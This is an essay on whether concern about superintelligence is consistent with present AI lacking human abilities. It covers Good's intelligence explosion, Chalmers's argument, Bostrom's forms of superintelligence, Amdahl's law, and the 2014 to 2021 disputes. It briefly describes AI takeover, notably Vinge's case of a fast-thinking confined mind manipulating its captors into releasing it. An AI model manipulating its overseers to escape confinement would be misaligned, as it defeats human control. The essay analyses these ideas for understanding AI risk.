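# Worrying about superintelligence while AI still falls short of human intelligence

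## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Since the 1950s, a fair number of people have believed both that the machines of their own day lacked important parts of human intelligence and that superintelligence was already a reason for concern. Critics have often treated this combination as confused, asking why anyone should worry if the machines are so limited.

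As of late 2026, even the view that AI falls short of human intelligence is in dispute, so the claim needs to be stated exactly. Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026) reports that on 21 November a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

### Two propositions

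Written out, the claim is:

1. Present AI lacks some abilities that matter for human intelligence.
2. There is reason now to work on the dangers of superintelligence.

Proposition 1 is about today's systems, and people who assert it usually have particular abilities in mind. The list in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) includes metacognition (monitoring and correcting one's own performance), common sense, updating one's knowledge, and understanding other people's minds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence published before December 2025, adds failures at simpler tasks, namely counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from a basic error during a long task.

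Proposition 2 is about a system that does not exist yet, and what people should do before it does. "Concern" here requires only thinking that the chance of disaster and the stakes together justify some effort, even if disaster is unlikely.

These two propositions do not conflict. A thirty-year-old is not old and still has good reason to pay into a pension. Getting from "AI is limited" to "there is nothing to worry about" requires another premise, perhaps that a technology deserves concern only once it nearly works, or that only a mind with the full range of human abilities can do serious damage. Either premise might be true, but it needs its own argument.

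Propositions 1 and 2 are consistent, but proposition 1 does not support proposition 2. If anything, a wide gap between AI and human intelligence is mild evidence that superintelligence is a long way off. Anyone who holds both propositions therefore needs a reason for concern that applies despite the gap. People commonly give three such reasons.

### What joins them

An AI system can do great harm without being general. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that a system might threaten a country's security and still not qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level in every area) because it cannot fold clothes. The paper singles out sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as dangerous capabilities.

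This reason assumes that great strength in one field is enough to make an AI dangerous, despite weaknesses elsewhere. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI with exceptional abilities in a few fields could transform society long before AGI. But it also points out that planning a biological attack takes both reasoning and domain knowledge, so a model with low general ability probably can't do much, however strong its best abilities are. Nobody knows how much general ability is needed. Even a superb hacking program is not a superintelligence, so the argument connects dangerous AI to superintelligence mainly through AI research. A system that excels at building AI could help build its own more general successors. This loop, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

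People also argue that human level is not a natural stopping point. Once a machine has the abilities AI now lacks, its speed, its memory and the ease of copying it would take it past us. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence. The argument assumes that machines can acquire the missing abilities with a practical amount of computing power. It also assumes that more speed and more copies produce better thinking, not just more of the same thinking.

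The remaining reason concerns lead time. Suppose that learning to control superintelligence takes *p* years of work, that the work starts after a delay of *d* years, and that superintelligence arrives in *T* years, where *T* is uncertain. The chance of being unready is then the probability that *T* is less than *p* + *d*. If *p* is fifteen, someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within fifteen years should expect a 20% chance of being unready even if the work starts today. Waiting ten years raises that to whatever chance they give to arrival within twenty-five years. A large gap between AI and human intelligence makes early arrival less likely, but waiting would be safe only if the gap made early arrival very unlikely.

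The argument depends on *p*. If control is easy, or if early work is useless because it concerns the wrong kind of machine, then waiting does little harm. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, takes the opposite view. He says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that companies are trying to build it and "we don't know how to do that safely". Acting early can also do harm. Some sceptics in the same programme argue that talk of doomsday draws attention away from harms already under way and could produce rules that favour the largest firms. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

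The arguments from machine advantages and from lead time also both assume, though their defenders don't always say so, that intelligence alone would not make a superintelligence good. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this assumption with a Kantian tradition in ethics, which holds that a more rational being understands better what is moral and is better able to act on it. If that tradition is right about machines, much of the worry goes away. But the view is contested, and it seems risky to rely on it to dismiss the worry.

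### Narrow, general, superintelligent

Narrow AI performs well in one domain but cannot transfer that skill to others. The usual example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else.

AGI is AI that matches a capable adult across the whole range of cognitive tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg independently suggested it in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Definitions now differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at a well-educated adult and turns it into a score. Genewein and colleagues require only median human performance on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT,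 defines AGI in economic terms, as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work" (quoted in Morris and colleagues).

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more basic argument that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. People differ in schooling, culture and available tools, and human competence is itself adapted to a fairly narrow set of tasks. This is a fair objection to naming the day AGI arrives. It weakens proposition 1 much less, because that proposition requires only that AI lack some particular abilities, which can be true without a sharp line for human level.

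The best-known definition of superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, from 2014. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar, which a system could miss even if it outthought every living person. Their superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

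None of these words describes current AI very well. Its capability is uneven, above human level at some tasks and well below it at others, which many researchers call "jagged". Morris and colleagues show how to measure this by subtracting the human average from a model's score on a task and dividing by the human standard deviation (the typical spread of people's scores). In a mathematics competition, the human average was 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 13.20. That is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average, roughly in the top 3% of a group that was strong at mathematics. On a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% and the model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below average and in about the bottom 16%.

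The average of those two results puts the model above human level, but two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and the calculation is only meant to illustrate the method. The model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the puzzles, which is above the human average there too. This shows that a particular weakness can disappear within one generation of models.

How far AI is from human level also depends on the definition. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts class ChatGPT as narrow AI, along with the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. On that view, ChatGPT is the wrong kind of system and human level is a long way off. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale classes the models behind ChatGPT as general AI, at the lowest AI level, "emerging". Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, explains that this means equal to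 an unskilled human or somewhat better. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay since revised, divides AGI into weak, partial and full, and suggests that OpenAI's o3 model might count as partial AGI when equipped with tools, at least in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.

Depending on the rating, the same family of models is nowhere near, at the lowest level, or arguably part of the way there. Progress between the ratings can't explain the disagreement, because the lowest rating is the most recent. The "narrow" label also seems the hardest to defend, because a program that drafts contracts and debugs code is plainly not confined to one domain, though its abilities are uneven.

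### How a language model works

The systems in dispute today are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. The network consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Text enters as numbers, each layer transforms them, and the last layer outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight, and a leading model has many billions of weights.

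During initial training, the network predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous collection of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Nobody types in facts or grammar rules, and whatever the network has learned is in its weights.

The result is a program that continues text, so it may well respond to a question with another question. To make it an assistant, developers train it on examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model produces many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

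Verifiable tasks are those whose results a computer can check quickly and mechanically, such as writing code that must pass tests or constructing a formal proof. Developers can reward success on these tasks millions of times at little cost. There is no such check for whether a business plan was wise. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on verifiable tasks may make models more uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that gains have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer.

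Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. At any one time, it can take into account only the text in its context window, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has supplied. A user can explain a new procedure there and the model can follow it, but the explanation is lost when the session ends unless some software saves it and puts it back into the window next time. A new employee, by contrast, gets better at the job by doing it. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for acquiring lasting knowledge and skill during use.

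An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The model itself only produces text. An ordinary program reads that text, carries out any command it contains (such as searching the web or editing a file), and adds the result to the context window. The model then produces the next step. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. Because the weights are numbers in a file, they can be copied, so a company with enough chips can run thousands of identical agents at once.

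Tools complicate any measurement of the gap between AI and human intelligence, since the same model does better with good tools than without them. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included. They admit this is a bit like concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator.

### Who holds what

People in this debate disagree about whether general intelligence is near and whether superintelligence is a present concern. The table names one person for each combination of answers. Daniel Kokotajlo's position comes from CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Cal Newport's from *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), and Bostrom's from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

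| | Superintelligence is a present concern | Superintelligence is not a present concern |
|---|---|---|
| **General intelligence is near** | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia |
| **It is not near, or there is no good reason to think so** | Nick Bostrom, in 2014 | Cal Newport, computer scientist and writer |

Proposition 1 is about what AI lacks today, not how soon AI will gain it, so the claim also fits views outside Bostrom's cell. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reports that the institute's researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Someone with those expectations can accept every item on the list of missing abilities. Among people who worry about superintelligence, only those who think AI already has the missing abilities must reject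 proposition 1.

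## Speed, memory and copying in the arguments of 1951 to 2014

The argument that machines would overtake people soon after matching them is older than artificial intelligence as a field. The mathematician Alan Turing made it in a talk for a BBC radio programme from Manchester, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and said that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought it would not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them to take control.

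The computer at Manchester University, where Turing worked, was nowhere near this. It did arithmetic, and late in 1951 a program on it solved simple chess problems by trying every move. But Turing was describing what would happen once machines had the abilities they lacked, so the computer's limits were relevant to how soon that might be, but hardly to what would happen afterwards.

### Good's intelligence explosion

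I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, turned the thought into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has five steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can.
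4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".
5. The explosion would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone, because a machine might be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design anything better than itself. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. As a better designer than people, it can design a machine better than any of theirs, and therefore better than itself. This argument works only if better designs exist and the machine's extra skill is enough to find them.

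This argument does not depend on speed, since a machine that thought at a human pace but was a better designer would be enough. Good's remarks on speed, quoted in a collection on organism.earth, are fairly cautious. He expected computers to have a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, but thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", doing a vast number of things at once. He also granted that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination. By 1965 programs could play decent draughts and prove simple theorems, but their enormous lead in arithmetic had not given them any imagination.

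Good was hopeful. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he made step 5 conditional on the machine being "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, complained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

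Vinge didn't think the machines of 1993 were close to human intelligence. Chess programs could beat almost everybody, and mathematical and design software had taken over much drudgery. But at a 1992 workshop he described, even the optimists put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and some participants thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. He expected critics of machine intelligence to keep getting favorable press for a while, and said it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before computers matched the brain's power. He was worried anyway, because he expected hardware to keep improving at its usual rate.

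### Chalmers's premises and who denies them

By 2010 computers could beat anyone at chess but couldn't reliably identify what was in a photograph. Chalmers thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, and that no one was close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. In his paper he tried to set out the case for an intelligence explosion carefully enough that anyone who rejects it has to say where it fails.

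He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
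4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, or a decision to stop.

Chalmers gives two reasons for premise 1. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and this emulation would be AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight ought to do so faster.

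For premise 2, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. If machine learning produces a human-level system, a better learning algorithm or more training should produce a better one. He concedes that brain emulation alone can't be extended this way, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

Premise 3 repeats Good's argument. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

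The table lists several critics and the part of this argument that each one denies. It draws on the paper and on *The Singularity: A Reply*, in which Chalmers answers 26 commentaries.

| Critic | Objection | What the objection denies |
|---|---|---|
| J. R. Lucas | Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, shows that people are more sophisticated than any machine | Premise 1: that the brain is a machine |
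| Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose | No computational machine can ever emulate human thought | Premise 1: that people will be able to emulate the brain |
| John Searle, Ned Block | An emulation might lack a mind or intelligence | Premise 1: that an emulation would be AI |
| Arkady Plotnitsky | The brain and its evolution may be too complex to reproduce | Premise 1: both reasons for it |
| Selmer Bringsjord | Human thought exceeds ordinary computation, and an ordinary computer cannot create a system that exceeds it | Premise 1, and the path from AI to AI++ |
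| Igor Aleksander | AI is far off, and designing anything above human level would take complete self-knowledge | The timing of premise 1, and premise 2 |
| Drew McDermott | Each improvement may be smaller than the one before | Premise 3 |

Most of these objections concern premise 1, and several are about what minds are. Chalmers sets aside Searle's and Block's objections by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He answers Dreyfus and Penrose by pointing out that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on some unusual physical process, engineers might build a machine that uses it too.

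Some commentators did not deny any premise but were still unimpressed by the argument. Prinz (2013) stresses the escape clause, since the likelihood of AI++ depends on how likely defeaters are. According to Chalmers, the economist Robin Hanson found the conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce the same growth in intelligence on their own.

McDermott's objection seems to merit the most attention, partly because it grants so much. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as at the start, though it is unclear exactly what that means. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence can keep increasing for ever without rising more than about 21% above its starting level.

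Chalmers thinks the gains could just as well grow. He says that fairly small differences in design ability among people seem to produce very large differences in what they design, and his example is Turing, whom he credits with the computer. The example is suggestive, but Turing is one case and he had colleagues. In his reply, Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument and is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Measurements of AI speeding up AI research came only much later.

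Chalmers shows that the argument also works without general intelligence, provided that one ability can amplify itself and has some connection to other abilities that people care about. His example is programming, because a system that programs better than people might write one that programs better still. In principle, the process could start with a machine whose overall intelligence was far below ours. Chalmers knew of no clear example of such a machine, and he left open how far an explosion in programming would carry over to science or war. If he is right, though, the number of abilities AI lacks is less important than whether the self-amplifying ability is among them.

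McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett both objected that other subjects, such as nuclear war and dependence on the internet, deserved the attention more. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having perhaps a hundred people think hard about it, while thousands could still think about the internet and millions about the environment. Someone who expects human-level AI to take several decades can still accept this modest request.

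### Bostrom's three forms and the digital advantages

Good and Chalmers were mainly interested in machines that design better machines. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also asks how one mind can be better than another in the first place. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for an online reading group that worked through the book that year, summarises his three answers:

- A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but faster.
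- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best on tasks that people can break into parts and work on at the same time.
- A **quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

Bostrom thought that any of these could eventually lead to the others. A fast enough mind, for instance, would have time to work out how to build a better one.

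He illustrates speed with a brain emulation on fast hardware, in a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The thesis figure is sound, since four hours would give the emulation 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without a break. He says it could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though for a fall of one metre it would be nearer an hour and a quarter. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

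The chapter containing these ideas, *Forms of Superintelligence*, also lists the advantages of digital hardware:

| | Human brain | Digital machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of basic elements | Neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second | A 2014 processor runs at about 2 billion |
| Speed of internal signals | 120 metres a second at most | Up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
| Number of elements | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons, which must fit in a skull | Enough to fill a warehouse, or more |
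| Working memory | Four or five items at once | Room for far more |
| Long-term storage | About a billion bits, on one estimate | A cheap smartphone holds roughly a hundred times that |

Signal speed limits how large a mind can be and still work as a unit. Bostrom calculates that if a signal must travel between any two parts and back within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet. Processors also don't tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades.

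The software advantages are less quantitative. Programmers can change a program and see what happens, which is very hard to do with a living brain. They can copy a program as often as the hardware allows, whereas a new human starts out helpless and remembers nothing its parents learned. Copies that share a goal would avoid much of the friction that slows human organisations, and copies of a suitable design could pool what each had learned. Designers could also give a machine dedicated circuits for engineering or business strategy, like those people have for vision. Bostrom suggests that seeing feels easier than geometry because the brain has special machinery for seeing but must do geometry with clumsy general-purpose thought.

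The differences in speed and storage in the table don't translate directly into differences in intelligence. A switch that flips ten million times faster than a neuron does not give a mind that thinks ten million times faster, because the brain's neurons all work at once. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred steps in sequence, and it makes up for this by running enormous numbers of processes in parallel. This was Good's point about ultraparallel machines. In 2014 the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers, though the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for the brain. A phone with a hundred times the brain's storage capacity doesn't understand anything, so capacity alone doesn't explain why its owner does.

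Bostrom put the best AI of 2014 far below the ordinary human adult on any reasonable measure of general intellectual ability. He listed advantages that a machine would already have when it reached the human level of general ability.

### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge had already seen the trouble with relying on speed. To argue that no one could safely confine a superintelligence, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly. One week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that also led to release. He called such fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and thought that "strong superhumanity" would be more profound. To explain the difference, he imagined a dog's mind sped up enormously and asked whether even a thousand years of a dog's life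 would produce one human insight.

Speed would presumably improve only the abilities a mind already has. A mind running a million times faster could easily solve a problem that would otherwise take it ten thousand years, but a problem beyond its abilities would stay unsolved at any speed. The chess programs of 1993 would have played better chess on faster computers, but they still could not have held a conversation.

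The objection is a good one against anyone who infers from a limited machine's clock rate that it is nearly superintelligent. It is much weaker against Bostrom's example, which starts from an emulated human with every human ability. People have gone from stone tools to particle physics with roughly the same brains, mostly by having more time and more written records. A person with enough paper and patience can also carry out the steps of any computer program, which no dog can do. If humans are past some threshold of generality, a thousand years of human thought in a day could produce a great deal that is new.

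Vinge added in brackets that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast. AI researchers are trying to do roughly this, changing the design as well as the speed. If one design change succeeded, the new system would have the full speed advantage immediately. A machine could therefore be fast and limited for decades and then stop being limited rather suddenly. Whether that would happen depends on how many separate abilities are missing and whether they arrive together, neither of which can be worked out from the speed figures.

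### What happens when only part of the work speeds up

Even a fast mind with nothing missing has to wait for things. Cells take time to grow, and factories take time to build. Suppose that faster thinking accelerates a share *p* of some piece of work by a factor *s*, while the rest takes as long as before. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the slow part still takes 1 − *p*, and the fast part now takes *p*/*s*. Therefore:

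total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used similar reasoning in 1967 about the limits of running programs on many processors.

A research project might take 100 weeks, with 90 weeks of thinking and 10 weeks of waiting for experiments, so *p* is 0.9. If a machine thinks 1,000 times faster, *s* is 1,000, and the 90 weeks of thinking shrink to about fifteen hours. The 10 weeks of waiting remain, so the project takes 10.09 weeks and the total speed-up is about 9.9. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise the total speed-up only to 10.

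The most dramatic version of the argument is the "speed explosion", which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. He quotes a short statement of it that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. If computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and human-level AI takes over the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed has become infinite. Chalmers notes that physics would rule out infinite speed, and that Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument.

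The formula shows that the prediction of infinite speed fails well before physical limits matter. If manufacturing takes a tenth of each two-year cycle, and nothing speeds it up, then no doubling can take less than about ten weeks. Speed would still double nearly five times a year, but it would never become infinite in finite time.

Chalmers offers another example in answer to McDermott. Even if machines could not become much more intelligent than people, he says, speed and numbers might produce a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being would surely be far beyond us. But the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, so a very fast mind might finish the physics in a second and still need years to obtain the material.

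One decent reply is that work can go on in parallel. A machine waiting for one experiment can run a hundred others, and if it has copies, each can take a different project. Each result takes just as long, but far more results arrive each year, and the formula leaves out this gain because it describes one fixed job. Parallel work helps when the projects are independent, but less so when each experiment depends on the result of the last or when laboratories are scarce.

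More minds also don't reliably produce proportionately more discoveries. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment was much harder than the one before. These are forum comments and the figures are rough, but the decline they describe would weaken an argument that relies on a million copies of an AI. Identical copies might also have one disadvantage compared with a million people, since they would all have the same blind spots.

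Another reply, central to Vinge's case, is that simulation can replace some of the waiting. He argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can ask "what if" in their heads instead of trying everything out in the world. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would gain a similar advantage over people. In the formula, simulation moves work from the slow share to the fast one, so *p* rises. This works where people already know the underlying rules well, as in circuit design. Where they don't, someone has to do the slow experiments to check the simulation.

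I give most weight to the reply that *p* is not fixed. A mind with years of thinking time for every week of waiting could use some of it to shorten the waits, by designing faster instruments or finding an experiment that settles the question in fewer rounds. With *s* still at 1,000, raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the total speed-up from 9.9 to about 91, and raising it to 0.999 increases the speed-up to about 500. But each of those steps requires removing nine-tenths of the remaining delay, and some delays have physical or legal causes that cleverness may not overcome.

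At 9.9 times the speed, the sixty-three years between Turing's talk and Bostrom's book would take a little over six. The bottleneck makes the change slower than one would expect from the raw speed figures, but still fast by ordinary standards.

The speed of the change matters a good deal for whether anyone should prepare in advance. Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff", and says its pace depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving the system and how hard the system is to improve. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives people time to try things and correct their mistakes. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so only preparations made beforehand would help. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely. The formula gives some reason to doubt a fast one, at least where progress depends on factories or experiments. His middle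 case, lasting months or years, therefore deserves considerable weight. In that case, he expected people to have time to use existing institutions and security systems but not to develop new ones.

Bostrom also insisted that how fast a takeoff happens is a separate question from when it happens. Someone could believe that human-level AI was very distant, or have no opinion about when it would arrive, and still expect superintelligence to follow quickly once it did. Such a person could take the weakness of the machines of 2014 as a reason to think there was time to prepare, but not as a reason to put off preparing until the machines were strong.

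## The dispute of 2014 to 2021 over whether it was too early to worry

Bostrom's 2014 book brought superintelligence to a wide public, and journalists began asking AI researchers about it. Many answered that existing machines were far too limited for anyone to worry yet. Most didn't claim that superintelligence was impossible, but thought people could deal with any danger later, when they knew what kind of machine it would be.

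### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The most impressive AI of these years played board games. In 1997 the best Go program beat an eleven-year-old, but only with a head start of eleven stones. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional on equal terms, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion, by four games to one. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts this history in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), where he also wrote that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test.

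AlphaGo searched ahead through possible moves, as chess programs had done for decades, but Go has far too many moves for a program to try them all. Neural networks narrowed the search by suggesting promising moves and estimating who was winning. DeepMind first trained these networks on records of human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started by playing randomly against itself, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusted its network's weights to favour the moves the search had found to be good and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network then guided the next search. According to MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), three days of this took it far beyond any human player. Later that year, AlphaZero used the same method to overtake the best programs at chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

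The method worked for several games, but DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each one, and the network that played Go could not have made a legal move in chess. The method also needs exact rules, so that the program can play millions of practice games, and a clear winner at the end of each game. Most human work has neither. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) accepts that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not been much use outside board games, but credits them with showing how to build a larger system out of several models.

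People also learn from far less practice. The same notes mention an AI that needed 45,000 years of game time to learn the video game Dota, which professionals learn in under ten years. Researchers use "sample efficiency" to mean how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. A large cluster of computers could get through those 45,000 years quickly by playing many games at once, which made up for the slow learning, but this works only where large amounts of practice are easy to get.

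### Mars and the survey of 2016

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known argument for waiting. He compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars", which might be a real problem one day, but only after people got there.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the analogy false in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He pointed out that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were already spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there.

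Alexander took the comparison literally. Suppose Mars can support 10 billion people, and it starts with 100 colonists whose number doubles every twenty years. The colony takes about 523 years to reach three-quarters of the limit, and only about eight more to reach the limit. (Alexander gives 458 and 464 years, but the error doesn't affect his point.) Colonists who waited until the three-quarters mark to worry about the limit would have wasted five centuries. However, the example assumes steady doubling, and nobody could measure machine intelligence the way colonists can count themselves.

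Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to bring some data to the dispute. In March 2016 the main American association for AI research sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour for long and significant contributions to the field. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies:

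| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and reported that for 92.5% of the respondents superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article's headline said that experts did not think it was a threat to humanity.

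In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni's survey had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. They added that Bostrom had asked about this in his survey of the most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity on balance, or catastrophic. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni, and was surprised to find himself counted among the unworried. If a risk could be dismissed for being that far away, he and Dafoe said, people should also ignore the worst risks of climate change. They also noted that Etzioni could have run the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

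Another problem was that respondents could choose only one answer. Someone who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years would have had to tick "more than 25 years", since that was more likely. The survey therefore could not record the 30% chance, which is what the case for early preparation depends on.

In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that claims about risk should rest on data. He also told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of fifty or a hundred years. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, so the two men disagreed less about timing than about what it implied.

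### Kelly, Chollet and Mitchell

Other critics thought the idea of superintelligence, or of an intelligence explosion, rested on a mistake about what intelligence is. Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly also thought any mind must make trade-offs. He said that two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo people at every physical feat, but no single machine can outdo an average person at all of them.

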